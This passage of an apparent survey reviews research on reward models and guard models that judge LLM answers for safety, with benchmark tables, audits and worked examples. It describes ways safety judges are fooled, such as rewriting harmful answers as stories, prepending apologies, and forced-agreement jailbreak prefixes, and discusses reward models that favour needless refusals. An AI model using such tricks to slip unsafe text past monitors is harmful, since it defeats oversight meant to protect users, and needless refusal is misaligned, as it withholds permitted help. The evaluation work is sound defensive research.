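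The results depended heavily on the evaluator. On 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, the Beaver reward and cost models rated answers as clearly less harmful when the penalty was higher. GPT-4o-mini, used as an LLM judge, gave nearly the same ratings with no penalty, the calibrated penalty and a much larger one.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini confuses safety with general quality. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That may be true, but the Beaver models could also share errors with the cost model that selected the answers, because the researchers trained that model on BeaverTails comparisons. Human safety labels could help distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment had none.

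### A safety budget for every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind BeaverTails, aim for a stricter limit in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and deducts safety costs from it while the model writes. If the budget is 10 and the first three passages have safety costs of 4, 3 and 2, one unit remains, so a fourth passage with a cost of 2 would exceed the budget. The method gives any answer that runs out of budget a very large penalty.

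A low average cost across other answers therefore can't make up for a harmful passage. The argument also requires that costs are never negative, because harmless text with a negative cost could restore the budget. The Safe RLHF cost model gives safe answers negative scores, so an operator would have to set those scores to zero for the argument to apply.

The theorem treats the penalty for exceeding the budget as infinite, so any chance of exceeding it would make the expected cost infinite. If the best way of writing answers has a finite expected cost, its answers therefore stay within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. But the budget limits the learned cost, not actual harm. If the cost model assigns zero cost to the advice to mix bleach and vinegar, that advice can stay within the budget every time.

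The working system also differs from the theorem. It uses a large finite penalty and searches a limited number of continuations. A small neural network, trained on earlier answers, predicts whether each continuation will stay within the budget. These approximations can fail even if the cost model is perfect.

In experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of answers stayed within a budget of 10, whereas under the theorem the ideal system would always do so. With Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, the figure was 100%. Ji and colleagues call these figures safety rates, but they measured them with the same cost model used during generation. They left jailbreaks to future work.

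### The cost of scoring many candidates

Selection takes even more computation when the system scores unfinished text. Best-of-N calls the judge once for each complete answer, but a tree search may call it at every step for each of several possible continuations.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, compared best-of-N with two kinds of tree search, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. They tested the methods on Llama 3 8B, with the guard model Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer. The attack forced the model to begin its answer as if it had already agreed to a harmful request. With about 90 trillion calculations, roughly 50% of attacks succeeded against best-of-N, about 70% against beam search and about 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

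When beam search considered four continuations at each point instead of two, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 78.1% to 56.2%. But computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion calculations, even though the guard model had only an eighth as many parameters as the main model.

The researchers reduced this computation by training a reward model that, like SEAT's, scores every possible next token in a single call. They started from Llama Guard 3 1B and trained it on 4 million examples to predict the guard model's own scores. The search also excludes tokens that never appeared in the training data, because the reward model's scores for them could be arbitrary.

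The table compares the methods with the same amount of computation.

| Method | Successful attacks on Harmful HEx-PHI | Successful attacks on Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 trillion calculations to reduce the attack success rate to around 40%, while the best alternative needed about 190 trillion. With a wider search that kept 64 partial answers, the success rate fell to 33.6%.

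The faster reward model copies the guard model's scores, including its mistakes. On a scale from about −10 to +10, most of its predictions were within one point of the guard model's score. Its speed makes a much wider search practical, which also gives the system more chances to find unsafe text that the guard model scores too highly. The attack success rate kept falling up to a width of 64, so Qiu and colleagues found no sign of over-optimization in that range. But the answers had at most 32 new tokens, too few to show whether a longer answer would become harmful later.

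## Benchmarks of reward models on safety, and a comparison with users

Replacing one reward model with another halved the share of unsafe answers in Wachi and colleagues' experiment. Developers often choose a reward model using public benchmarks, which mainly test whether it ranks a good answer to a request above a bad one. Best-of-N needs this skill. A trigger also needs scores that are comparable across requests, and a rewriter needs high scores to go to answers that people can use. In all the tests below, a high score means a better or safer answer.

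### Ranking the better answer first

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if

$$R(x, y_{\text{better}}) > R(x, y_{\text{worse}})$$

RewardBench uses pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason that people can check. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Earlier tests instead used held-out human preferences, but annotators disagree so often that accuracy on those tests tops out at about 60% to 70%.

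Its safety part has 740 items.

| Requests | Items | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | 100 | Refusal |
| Offensive requests | 100 | Refusal |
| Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that models should decline | 136 | Refusal |
| Unsafe requests from XSTest | 154 | Refusal |
| Harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous | 250 | Helpful answer |

A scorer that always preferred the refusal would get only 490 of the 740 items right, or 66%, because the others are harmless requests that should be answered. A single percentage doesn't show whether a reward model's errors come from preferring harmful answers or needless refusals. ArmoRM, the reward model in ETA, got 92.2% of the safety items right and had the highest overall score among the open models that Lambert and colleagues list. Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted as an LLM judge, got 69.2%, three points more than a scorer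 that always preferred the refusal.

### Separating safety from style

A reward model can do well on such pairs without judging their content if the better answers look more polished. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to control for this. Its safety part has 284 harmful requests and 157 harmless ones that sound dangerous. GPT-4o wrote the good answers. It also wrote needless refusals to the harmless requests, using an overcautious system prompt. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers.

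Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one gives nine comparisons per request. In three of them, both answers have the same style. In another three the better answer has the more elaborate style, and in the remaining three the worse answer does.

Across all subjects, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked the better answer first 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6% of the time when the worse answer did. On safety, it still averaged 95.7% over all nine comparisons, compared with 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code.

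The safety pairs are probably easier because a refusal looks very different from a set of harmful instructions. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with Nemotron-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and length. Its correctness score clearly separated good answers from bad ones only on safety. The harmful answers and the refusals also come from different language models, so some difference in style remains.

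A high safety score on this benchmark therefore shows that a reward model can distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer, but it is weaker evidence that the model would detect one dangerous sentence in a helpful answer. Both versions of the sink answer explain how to clear the drain and differ mainly in whether they include the instruction to add vinegar after bleach.

### RewardBench 2 and recent scores

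*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025) is a harder version of the test. For most subjects, including safety, the reward model must score the one good answer above all three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 450 safety items are based on CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should not comply. The researchers left out topics on which people disagree about the right behaviour and checked every safety item by hand.

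Each item in the safety part of RewardBench 2 has one good answer that declines, sometimes only in part, and three bad ones that comply. In one item, the user wants a detailed guide to building a tattoo gun at home. The good answer refuses and warns of infection and scarring, and the bad ones explain how to build it. A reward model that always ranked the declining answer first would score 100%, so these items can't detect a preference for needless refusals. RewardBench and RM-Bench can, because they include harmless requests.

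More recent scores come from *RM-OPD*, in which Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models with 7 billion parameters. Each model reads two answers, writes a critique and names the better one. The researchers first trained separate models for mathematics, code and safety, then trained one model to reproduce the judgments of all three. The table gives safety accuracy in percent.

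| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | Reward model | – | – | 96.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | – | – | 96.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | – | 95.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | – | – | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | – | – | 88.1 |
| RM-OPD, built on Qwen2.5-7B | Generative reward model | 93.9 | 96.8 | 84.0 |
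| Qwen2.5-7B without this training | LLM judge | 82.6 | 85.1 | 69.8 |

The scalar reward models did better on RewardBench 2 than the much larger commercial judges. Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The commercial providers' filters may have blocked some requests, and LLM judges rating answers one at a time often gave several answers the same rating, which earned only part of a point.

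The RM-OPD model compares two answers, so it could choose between a draft and a rewrite, but it doesn't give a single draft a score that a trigger could check against a threshold.

Accuracy on safety seems to depend more on the training examples than on size or general ability. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the same combination of preference datasets. The one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 89.6% of the safety items right, and the one built on the 70-billion-parameter version got 88.4%. Su and colleagues started from a reasoning model that got 71.9% on the safety part of RewardBench. Training the model on mathematics lowered its score to 68.9%, and adding code lowered the score to 68.0%. The score rose to 82.2% only when they added safety examples.

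### What the 0.87 correlation covers

Malik and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how well reward models do at best-of-N. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked, so the scores account for about three quarters of the variation in that quality.

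The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual knowledge, following instructions and general chat. None of the tests measured unsafe answers or needless refusals, and safety is only one of six parts of the benchmark average. The result is good evidence that RewardBench 2 helps find reward models that select correct answers, but it doesn't show that reward models with higher safety scores select safer answers.

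Of two reward models built on the same language model, the one that got more safety items right selected answers that scored lower on the seven tests. It was trained on the Skywork preference mix dataset and got 91.1% of the safety items right, and its selected answers averaged 49.2 points. The other, trained on the Tulu preference mix, got 78.7% of the safety items right, but its selected answers averaged 53.6 points.

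The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many right that there were few wrong answers for the reward models to distinguish from right ones. An experiment on safety would face the same problem, because nearly all of a modern chatbot's answers to ordinary requests are safe. It would therefore need requests that sometimes lead the chatbot to write something dangerous.

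In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found a weaker correlation, 0.55, between the results of four reward models and those of language models that other researchers had trained on the reward models' scores. The figure combines tests of mathematics, code and safety. A correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The result concerns training, not the selection of finished answers.

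### Perfect rankings without a usable threshold

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to safe and unsafe answers to two household questions. The numbers are invented.

| Request | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do I clear a blocked sink? | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| How do I get rid of a wasps' nest? | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, so its benchmark accuracy is 100%, and best-of-N would pick the safe answer each time. But a trigger with a threshold of 0 would let through the unsafe answer about the sink, which scored 2.5. A threshold of 3 would flag that answer, but it would also flag the safe answer about the wasp nest. No single threshold classifies all four answers correctly, because the unsafe sink answer scores higher than the safe wasp nest answer.

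Training on comparisons allows this because it never fixes a common zero point. For example, ArmoRM ranked 92.2% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, but in ETA its scores for safe and unsafe answers overlapped heavily when it received users' original questions without the images.

The Ties part of RewardBench 2 compares more answers at once. For a question such as naming a colour of the rainbow, every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one. But Ties compares answers to only one question at a time, and it has no safety items.

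An operator could run a better test by pooling the answers to all requests and counting how often a safe answer scores higher than an unsafe one, even if they respond to different requests. In the example, the reward model gets three of the four comparisons right, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Existing benchmark answers already have safety labels, so this test requires no new annotation.

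The operator would have to repeat the test after switching reward models, because their score ranges differ. Switching to a different rewriter could also affect scores. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model, or a closely related model, slightly higher than other reward models do. This bias may have little effect when all the candidates come from one model. But if a second model writes the correction, its text could gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to safety.

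### Typos, formatting and language

Real requests contain typos and stray links, and answers to them vary in format and language. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed *Reward Auditor*, first released in December 2025, to test whether reward models stay reliable under such changes. It measures a reward model's confidence in the better answer, defined as the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer that answer. If the better answer scores 2.0 higher than the other, the confidence is 88%. If typos in the request reduce the gap to 1.0, the confidence falls to 73%. The ranking is still correct, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

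The method then checks whether a drop across many pairs is larger than chance would produce.

1. For each pair, subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it.
2. Divide the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. The result is the effect size. Multiplying it by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, gives the test statistic $t$.
3. Randomly reverse the sign of some of the drops and recalculate $t$. If the change had no systematic effect, a rise in confidence would be as likely as a drop of the same size.
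4. Repeat step 3 $B$ times and count how often the new $t$ is at least as large as the original. If this happens $c$ times, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

Suppose confidence in 100 pairs falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The effect size is 0.25 and $t$ is 2.5. If 6 of 999 random versions reach that value, the p-value is 7/1,000, or 0.007. A reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen significance level and the effect size is above a margin that the operator sets. Testing many kinds of change can produce false findings by chance, so the researchers also use a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false.

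They tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten kinds of change to its text. The models included scalar reward models, prompted language models and models whose scores come from their own word probabilities. Five of the changes altered the request by adding emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typing errors. The other five altered the answers by replacing words with synonyms, adding detail, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or translating and restructuring it.

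Confidence fell in a much larger share of the models on safety and chat than on mathematics and code. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models are more robust on objective subjects. Another possible explanation is that many reward models are close to guessing on the mathematics and code in RM-Bench, so their confidence has little room to fall.

The safety results also depended on the benchmark. The same changes affected more models, and more strongly, on the safety items of RewardBench 2 than on those of RM-Bench. A reward model that passes on one set of requests may therefore fail on another.

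On harmful requests that call for a refusal, models that were sensitive to changes in the request were usually also sensitive to changes in the answer (rank correlation 0.90). The correlation was 0.65 on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Adding typos to requests is easy, so an operator could use it as a first check before testing longer or translated answers.

Translation had one of the strongest effects on chat, significantly lowering the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, with effect sizes of up to 0.74. For safety, the researchers call translation a potential major weakness, because the two kinds of translation had closely related effects across the models. This pattern alone doesn't show how large the effects were.

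Even a reward model that passes all these tests could be unreliable as a trigger, because the confidence depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose translation lowers both scores in the original sink example by 3 points, from 2.1 and −1.3 to −0.9 and −4.3. The difference is still 3.4 and the confidence is still 97%, but a system with a threshold of 0 would now flag the safe answer and needlessly rewrite it for people who use that language.

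Dialect or the mention of a particular group of people could shift scores in the same way, but the ten changes cover neither. An operator can test for this by changing only the dialect or the group mentioned, then recording how far each score moves and how many answers cross the threshold.

### Which answers people prefer

Benchmarks treat refusing a harmful request as the right answer, but a model can withhold harmful details in several ways. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared five types of answer in a study of 480 people in the United States. Each person rated eight exchanges, for 3,840 ratings.

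The participants played the role of a user. In one scenario, the user wants some classic jokes. Some participants read that they were collecting jokes for a light-hearted book, and others that they wanted jokes to use against a group of people. They then saw an answer that GPT-4o had written in advance. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of answer | Example for the joke request |
|---|---|
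| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with an explanation | Declines because some old jokes demean people |
| Redirection | Declines, but suggests reading about the history of comedy |
| Partial compliance | Describes why wordplay and slapstick have lasted, without telling a joke |
| Full compliance | Tells several classic jokes |

Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration. Full compliance did best, followed by partial compliance, explanations, redirections and direct refusals. Compared with full compliance, partial compliance lowered each positive rating by less than half as much as direct refusal did. Explanations scored slightly better than redirections, especially on transparency.

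The assigned motive had almost no effect on the ratings by itself. Whether the answer matched what the participant expected mattered much more.

The researchers couldn't check how well people kept to their roles, and each exchange was only one request and one answer. They also used mild, neutrally worded requests and screened every answer for harmful content, so the results may not apply to requests for weapons or poisons. The results are more relevant to drafts that a safety judge flags by mistake or because of a minor risk.

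### How reward models rank the same types of answer

Zheng and colleagues then scored the five types of answer with five scalar reward models and with GPT-4o as an LLM judge. They used 45 requests like those in the user study and 440 from CASE-Bench, a dataset of requests that look harmful but can be harmless in the right context. Each request appeared in three versions, one with no motive, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive.

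The reward models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of the four non-complying types, although people liked it best. Several models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. On the milder requests, however, reward models tended to favour full and partial compliance unless the motive was malicious, in which case they tended to favour direct refusals and explanations.

The reward models also disagreed with one another. On CASE-Bench, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and a Tulu reward model ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while the others ranked it lower. QRM-Gemma-2-27B got 95.8% of the safety items right on RewardBench 2, so a reward model can do well on a safety benchmark and still give its highest score to an answer that complies with a malicious user. The study's definition of full compliance required answers to maintain ethical standards, so these answers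 may have been less harmful than the ones in RewardBench 2, some of which came from jailbroken models.

### Why a rewriter may drift towards refusals

These rankings could affect how a system corrects answers. Suppose it writes four replacements for a flagged draft, and the reward model scores the direct refusal 1.6, the explanation 1.4, the redirection 0.9 and partial compliance 0.5. Best-of-N would send the direct refusal, the type that people liked least. If the system wrote only the partially compliant answer, it would fail a threshold of 0.8, and the system might send a fixed refusal instead. Neither refusal would raise the unsafe rate.

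A method such as TPO could strengthen the tendency, because it turns the differences between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers into instructions for the next attempt. If refusals score highest, the instructions may call for more of them. Zheng and colleagues did not test a rewriter, so how often this happens is unknown.

An operator can look for the problem by writing several safe answers of different types to the same request and comparing their scores. If refusals always score highest, the operator can use the safety score only to reject unsafe candidates and choose among the rest by helpfulness. But Wachi and colleagues showed that a reward model can select unsafe answers that a filter has missed, so the operator would need to check the final choices as well. ETA gave the reward model a fixed instruction under which refusals with helpful advice should score high.

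Training a reward model on users' ratings would not solve the problem, because the model would probably learn to reward answers that help people do harm. Participants liked full compliance even when their role was malicious, and those with malicious roles reacted more negatively to refusals than participants with harmless roles.

A partially compliant answer is deliberately vague and contains no open refusal, so a user may not realise that it leaves something out. Someone who needs a complete list of dangerous drug interactions could mistake a general description for one. A vague answer can also be unsafe. Someone who followed advice to combine a few household cleaners could produce chlorine gas, even if the advice contained no recipe.

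## Audits of safety judges against human labels

Three audits measured how often a safety judge's verdicts match those of people who read the same text. Benchmarks of paired answers don't show this, because they test only whether a reward model prefers the safer answer. In March 2025, Eiras and colleagues tested four guard models on 100 answers, and *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) tested 11 LLM judges that choose the safer of two answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four guard models with 6,642 human labels. None of the three audits tested scalar reward models.

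### The same harm in a different style

Besides retelling their answers as stories, Eiras and colleagues rewrote them as bullet points and in a news style. These changes also left the human labels almost unchanged. The table gives misses out of 50 unsafe answers, then false alarms out of 50 safe answers.

| Guard model | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
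| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

Rewriting the answers as bullet points changed little, but the HarmBench classifier missed twice as many when they were written in a news style and three times as many when they were written as stories. ShieldGemma missed half of the unsafe answers even in their original form. The sample is small, so even one miss in 50 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

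Three of the four guard models had more misses and fewer false alarms on stories than on plain answers, as they would with a more lenient threshold. The fourth, Llama Guard 3, was slightly stricter on stories. A threshold set on plain answers could therefore be too lenient or too strict for stories, depending on the guard model. Resetting the threshold for each style might recover some of the loss, but the audit can't show how much because it recorded only safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

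Deliberate manipulation can mislead safety judges more than style can. In the worst case, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, classified all 50 unsafe answers as safe.

### Apologies, order and wordiness

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts written by safety annotators. The judges were general models from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Each judge could choose either answer or call a tie.

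In one test, the judge compared an answer with a copy that opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. The rest of the text was the same, including the harmful parts, so the correct verdict was a tie. In a second, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how much one model's share of wins changed when they added the apology to all of its answers. They also measured the effect of swapping the order of the two answers.

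The table shows six of the 11 judges. In the first column, +100 would mean the judge always preferred the apology. The next two columns give shifts in percentage points, and a positive number for order means the judge favoured the first answer.

| LLM judge | Apology, identical text | Apology, different answers | Order, different answers | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −4 | 67% |
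| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +18 | 71% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | +13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

The first column exaggerates the practical effect because the two texts differed only in the apology, so even a slight preference could decide every comparison. A 15-point shift when comparing different answers is still large. If a system used GPT-4 Turbo to choose between a draft and its correction, an apology before unchanged harmful advice could help the failed correction win.

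Wordiness mattered much less. When the researchers lengthened answers without changing their meaning, no judge's results shifted by more than about 2.5 points. In the test with otherwise identical answers, most judges that had a preference chose the shorter version. Earlier studies found a preference for longer answers, but those answers often also contained more information.

How often a judge agreed with human annotators poorly predicted how well it resisted the influence of apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often, but apologies easily swayed its judgments. They hardly affected Command R Plus, which agreed least often. If the safer answers in a test usually contain apologies, a judge can agree with people by recognising the apology.

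The agreement figures, which ranged from 62% to 71%, may also be too low. The judges were instructed to call a tie when two answers were equally safe, but the researchers encouraged annotators to choose the better-quality answer in that case. A judge that followed its instructions would therefore sometimes disagree with the human label.

### Asking the same judge twice

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also repeated the comparisons with the judges' temperature set to zero, which should remove randomness in word choice. GPT-4 Turbo still changed 5.7% of its verdicts, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2%, and Mixtral 8x7B changed none. The researchers attribute part of this to the servers, which batch requests differently each time and so introduce tiny numerical differences. These can change a verdict when the judge assigns the two options almost equal probability.

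The overall share of wins moved by less than one point for every judge because the changes mostly cancelled out. A single user's answer might still pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

Later studies of general tasks found larger differences. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated each question 50 times with two OpenAI judges and measured an average flip rate of 14%. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 judges. Their average test-retest reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 on one set of comparisons and 0.911 on a harder set. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the newer judges, scored about 0.98 on both, but a judge this consistent can still repeat the same mistake.

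### What an ROC curve measures

A judge that gives a numeric score can misclassify answers because the operator chose a bad threshold or because its scores don't separate safe answers from unsafe ones. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve helps distinguish these causes. It plots the share of unsafe answers the judge catches against the share of safe answers it flags, at every possible threshold.

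Suppose three unsafe answers have risk scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four safe ones have scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Flag scores of at least | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Here the unsafe answer has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the area is 0.83. A perfect judge has an area of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. The area doesn't depend on a threshold or on the zero point of the scores, so the same test works for guard models and scalar reward models. In the earlier example with the sink and the wasps' nest, the reward model ranked three of four pairs correctly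 across requests, so its area is 0.75.

### Near chance on answers that looked harmful

*A Coin Flip for Safety* put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. The researchers made the requests directly and also used four kinds of automated attack. Human annotators saw only the answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, scored as harmful.

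The annotators rated each answer from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired annotators to label the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired annotators' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

The audit then tested AegisGuard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3 on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the large Gemma model's. It had been right on 83% of Eiras and colleagues' original 100 answers.

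Changing the threshold would not have helped much. For JailJudge's scores on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. If the scores of harmful and harmless answers formed two bell curves of equal width, then with an area of 0.64 even the best threshold would classify only 60% of a balanced set correctly. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful answers would also flag 78% of the harmless ones.

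### How the filter affects the result

StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the audit as harmful. According to the human labels, only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers were harmful, or about 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The guard models were therefore tested on StrongREJECT's false positives as well as its correct detections.

An invented example shows how much such a filter can change an audit's results. Suppose 9,000 of a model's 10,000 answers are plain refusals, which every judge passes. Another 500 are harmless but look suspicious, and the remaining 500 are harmful. The filter removes the refusals. A second judge gives refusals its lowest scores but can't tell the other two groups apart, and flags half of each.

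| Measure | All 10,000 answers | The 1,000 that the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 50% |
| Safe answers flagged | 2.6% | 50% |
| Unsafe answers missed | 50% | 50% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The filter makes the second judge's false-alarm rate look far higher. It doesn't change the miss rate here, because it keeps every harmful answer. In practice, harmful answers that one judge has flagged are probably easier for another to detect than those the first judge passed, so the audit may understate the miss rate among all harmful answers.

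*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives good evidence that guard models struggle to judge suspicious answers to harmful requests, but it doesn't show that they do no better than chance on a chatbot's ordinary traffic. Its findings are more relevant to the two-stage systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, where the stronger judge also receives only material that already looked suspicious. However, that judge may be much better than the four in the audit.

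The definition of "harmful" also matters. Annotators judged whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its information was correct, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. A rating of 3 covered partial compliance with serious caveats or incomplete instructions. A guard model trained to detect usable harmful details might reasonably pass such an answer. Some of the partially compliant answers that people liked in Zheng and colleagues' study could count as failures on this scale.

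*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), another audit of difficult cases, found higher accuracy than *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Its sample was chosen to include many answers on which automatic judges disagreed. Two of the researchers labelled 240 answers, settled their disagreements, and considered 108 of the answers ambiguous or partly compliant. On the other 132, GPT-4o, used as an LLM judge, matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama Guard 102 times (about 77%). Leaving out the borderline answers probably explains part of the difference between the two audits.

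### False alarms under repeated sampling

Attack studies often generate many answers to a request and count a success if a judge flags any of them. Even a low false-alarm rate can then produce a false success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ independent harmless answers is

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

This is about 10% for 100 answers, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. One attack in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts per request. With Gemma 3 1B, it had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful.

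This correction is rough because it uses an average, and false alarms may cluster on certain requests. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If half of the flagged answers were truly harmful and the errors were independent, the chance that the attack had worked at least once would be 50% with one flagged answer and 94% with four.

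When a rewriter retries until an answer passes, each retry gives the judge another chance to pass an unsafe answer by mistake, which can make the system's output look safer than it is. An evaluation that samples until the judge flags an answer accumulates false alarms instead, and can make the same system look too dangerous.

### Why a panel helps less than expected

A panel of judges can cancel out individual biases if they point in different directions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined Command R Plus, which largely ignored apologies, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which favoured answers in opposite positions. The majority vote was much less sensitive to superficial changes than most single judges, but apologies and answer order still affected it. It agreed with people 70% of the time, one percentage point less than Llama 3 70B alone. The researchers chose the panel using results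 from the same data, so it may resist bias less well on new data.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the average of the four guard models' scores had no clear relationship with human ratings either. The judges were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong. One judge was right on 54% of all answers but on only 17% of those the other three all misjudged. The judges may share weaknesses, but mistaken or debatable human labels could also make several judges appear wrong at once.

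Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel contains. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

Nine LLM judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 when deciding whether one sentence followed from another. This made them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges are worth 1.7 votes, and no number of judges can be worth more than 2.6. The result on RewardBench pairs was similar, at 2.0 votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any of the tests, so an operator may gain more from finding a better judge than from adding similar ones.

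### Newer judges

In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) tested prompted LLM judges, including several recent ones. Two models each answered 900 prompts designed to get around their safety training. The judges sorted the answers into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. Four human annotators labelled samples of each model's answers, and Bin Safi used their labels to estimate the share of compliant answers in each full set.

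| Judge | Compliant answers from Qwen2.5 7B | Compliant answers from Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |
| People, estimated | 27.1% | 28.2% |

The small judges mostly labelled compliant answers as evasive. Llama 3.1 8B did not label any of the Gemma model's 900 answers compliant, yet it agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 78% of them, because most were clear refusals. A system that corrected only answers labelled compliant would have corrected none of them. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal this problem without any human labels.

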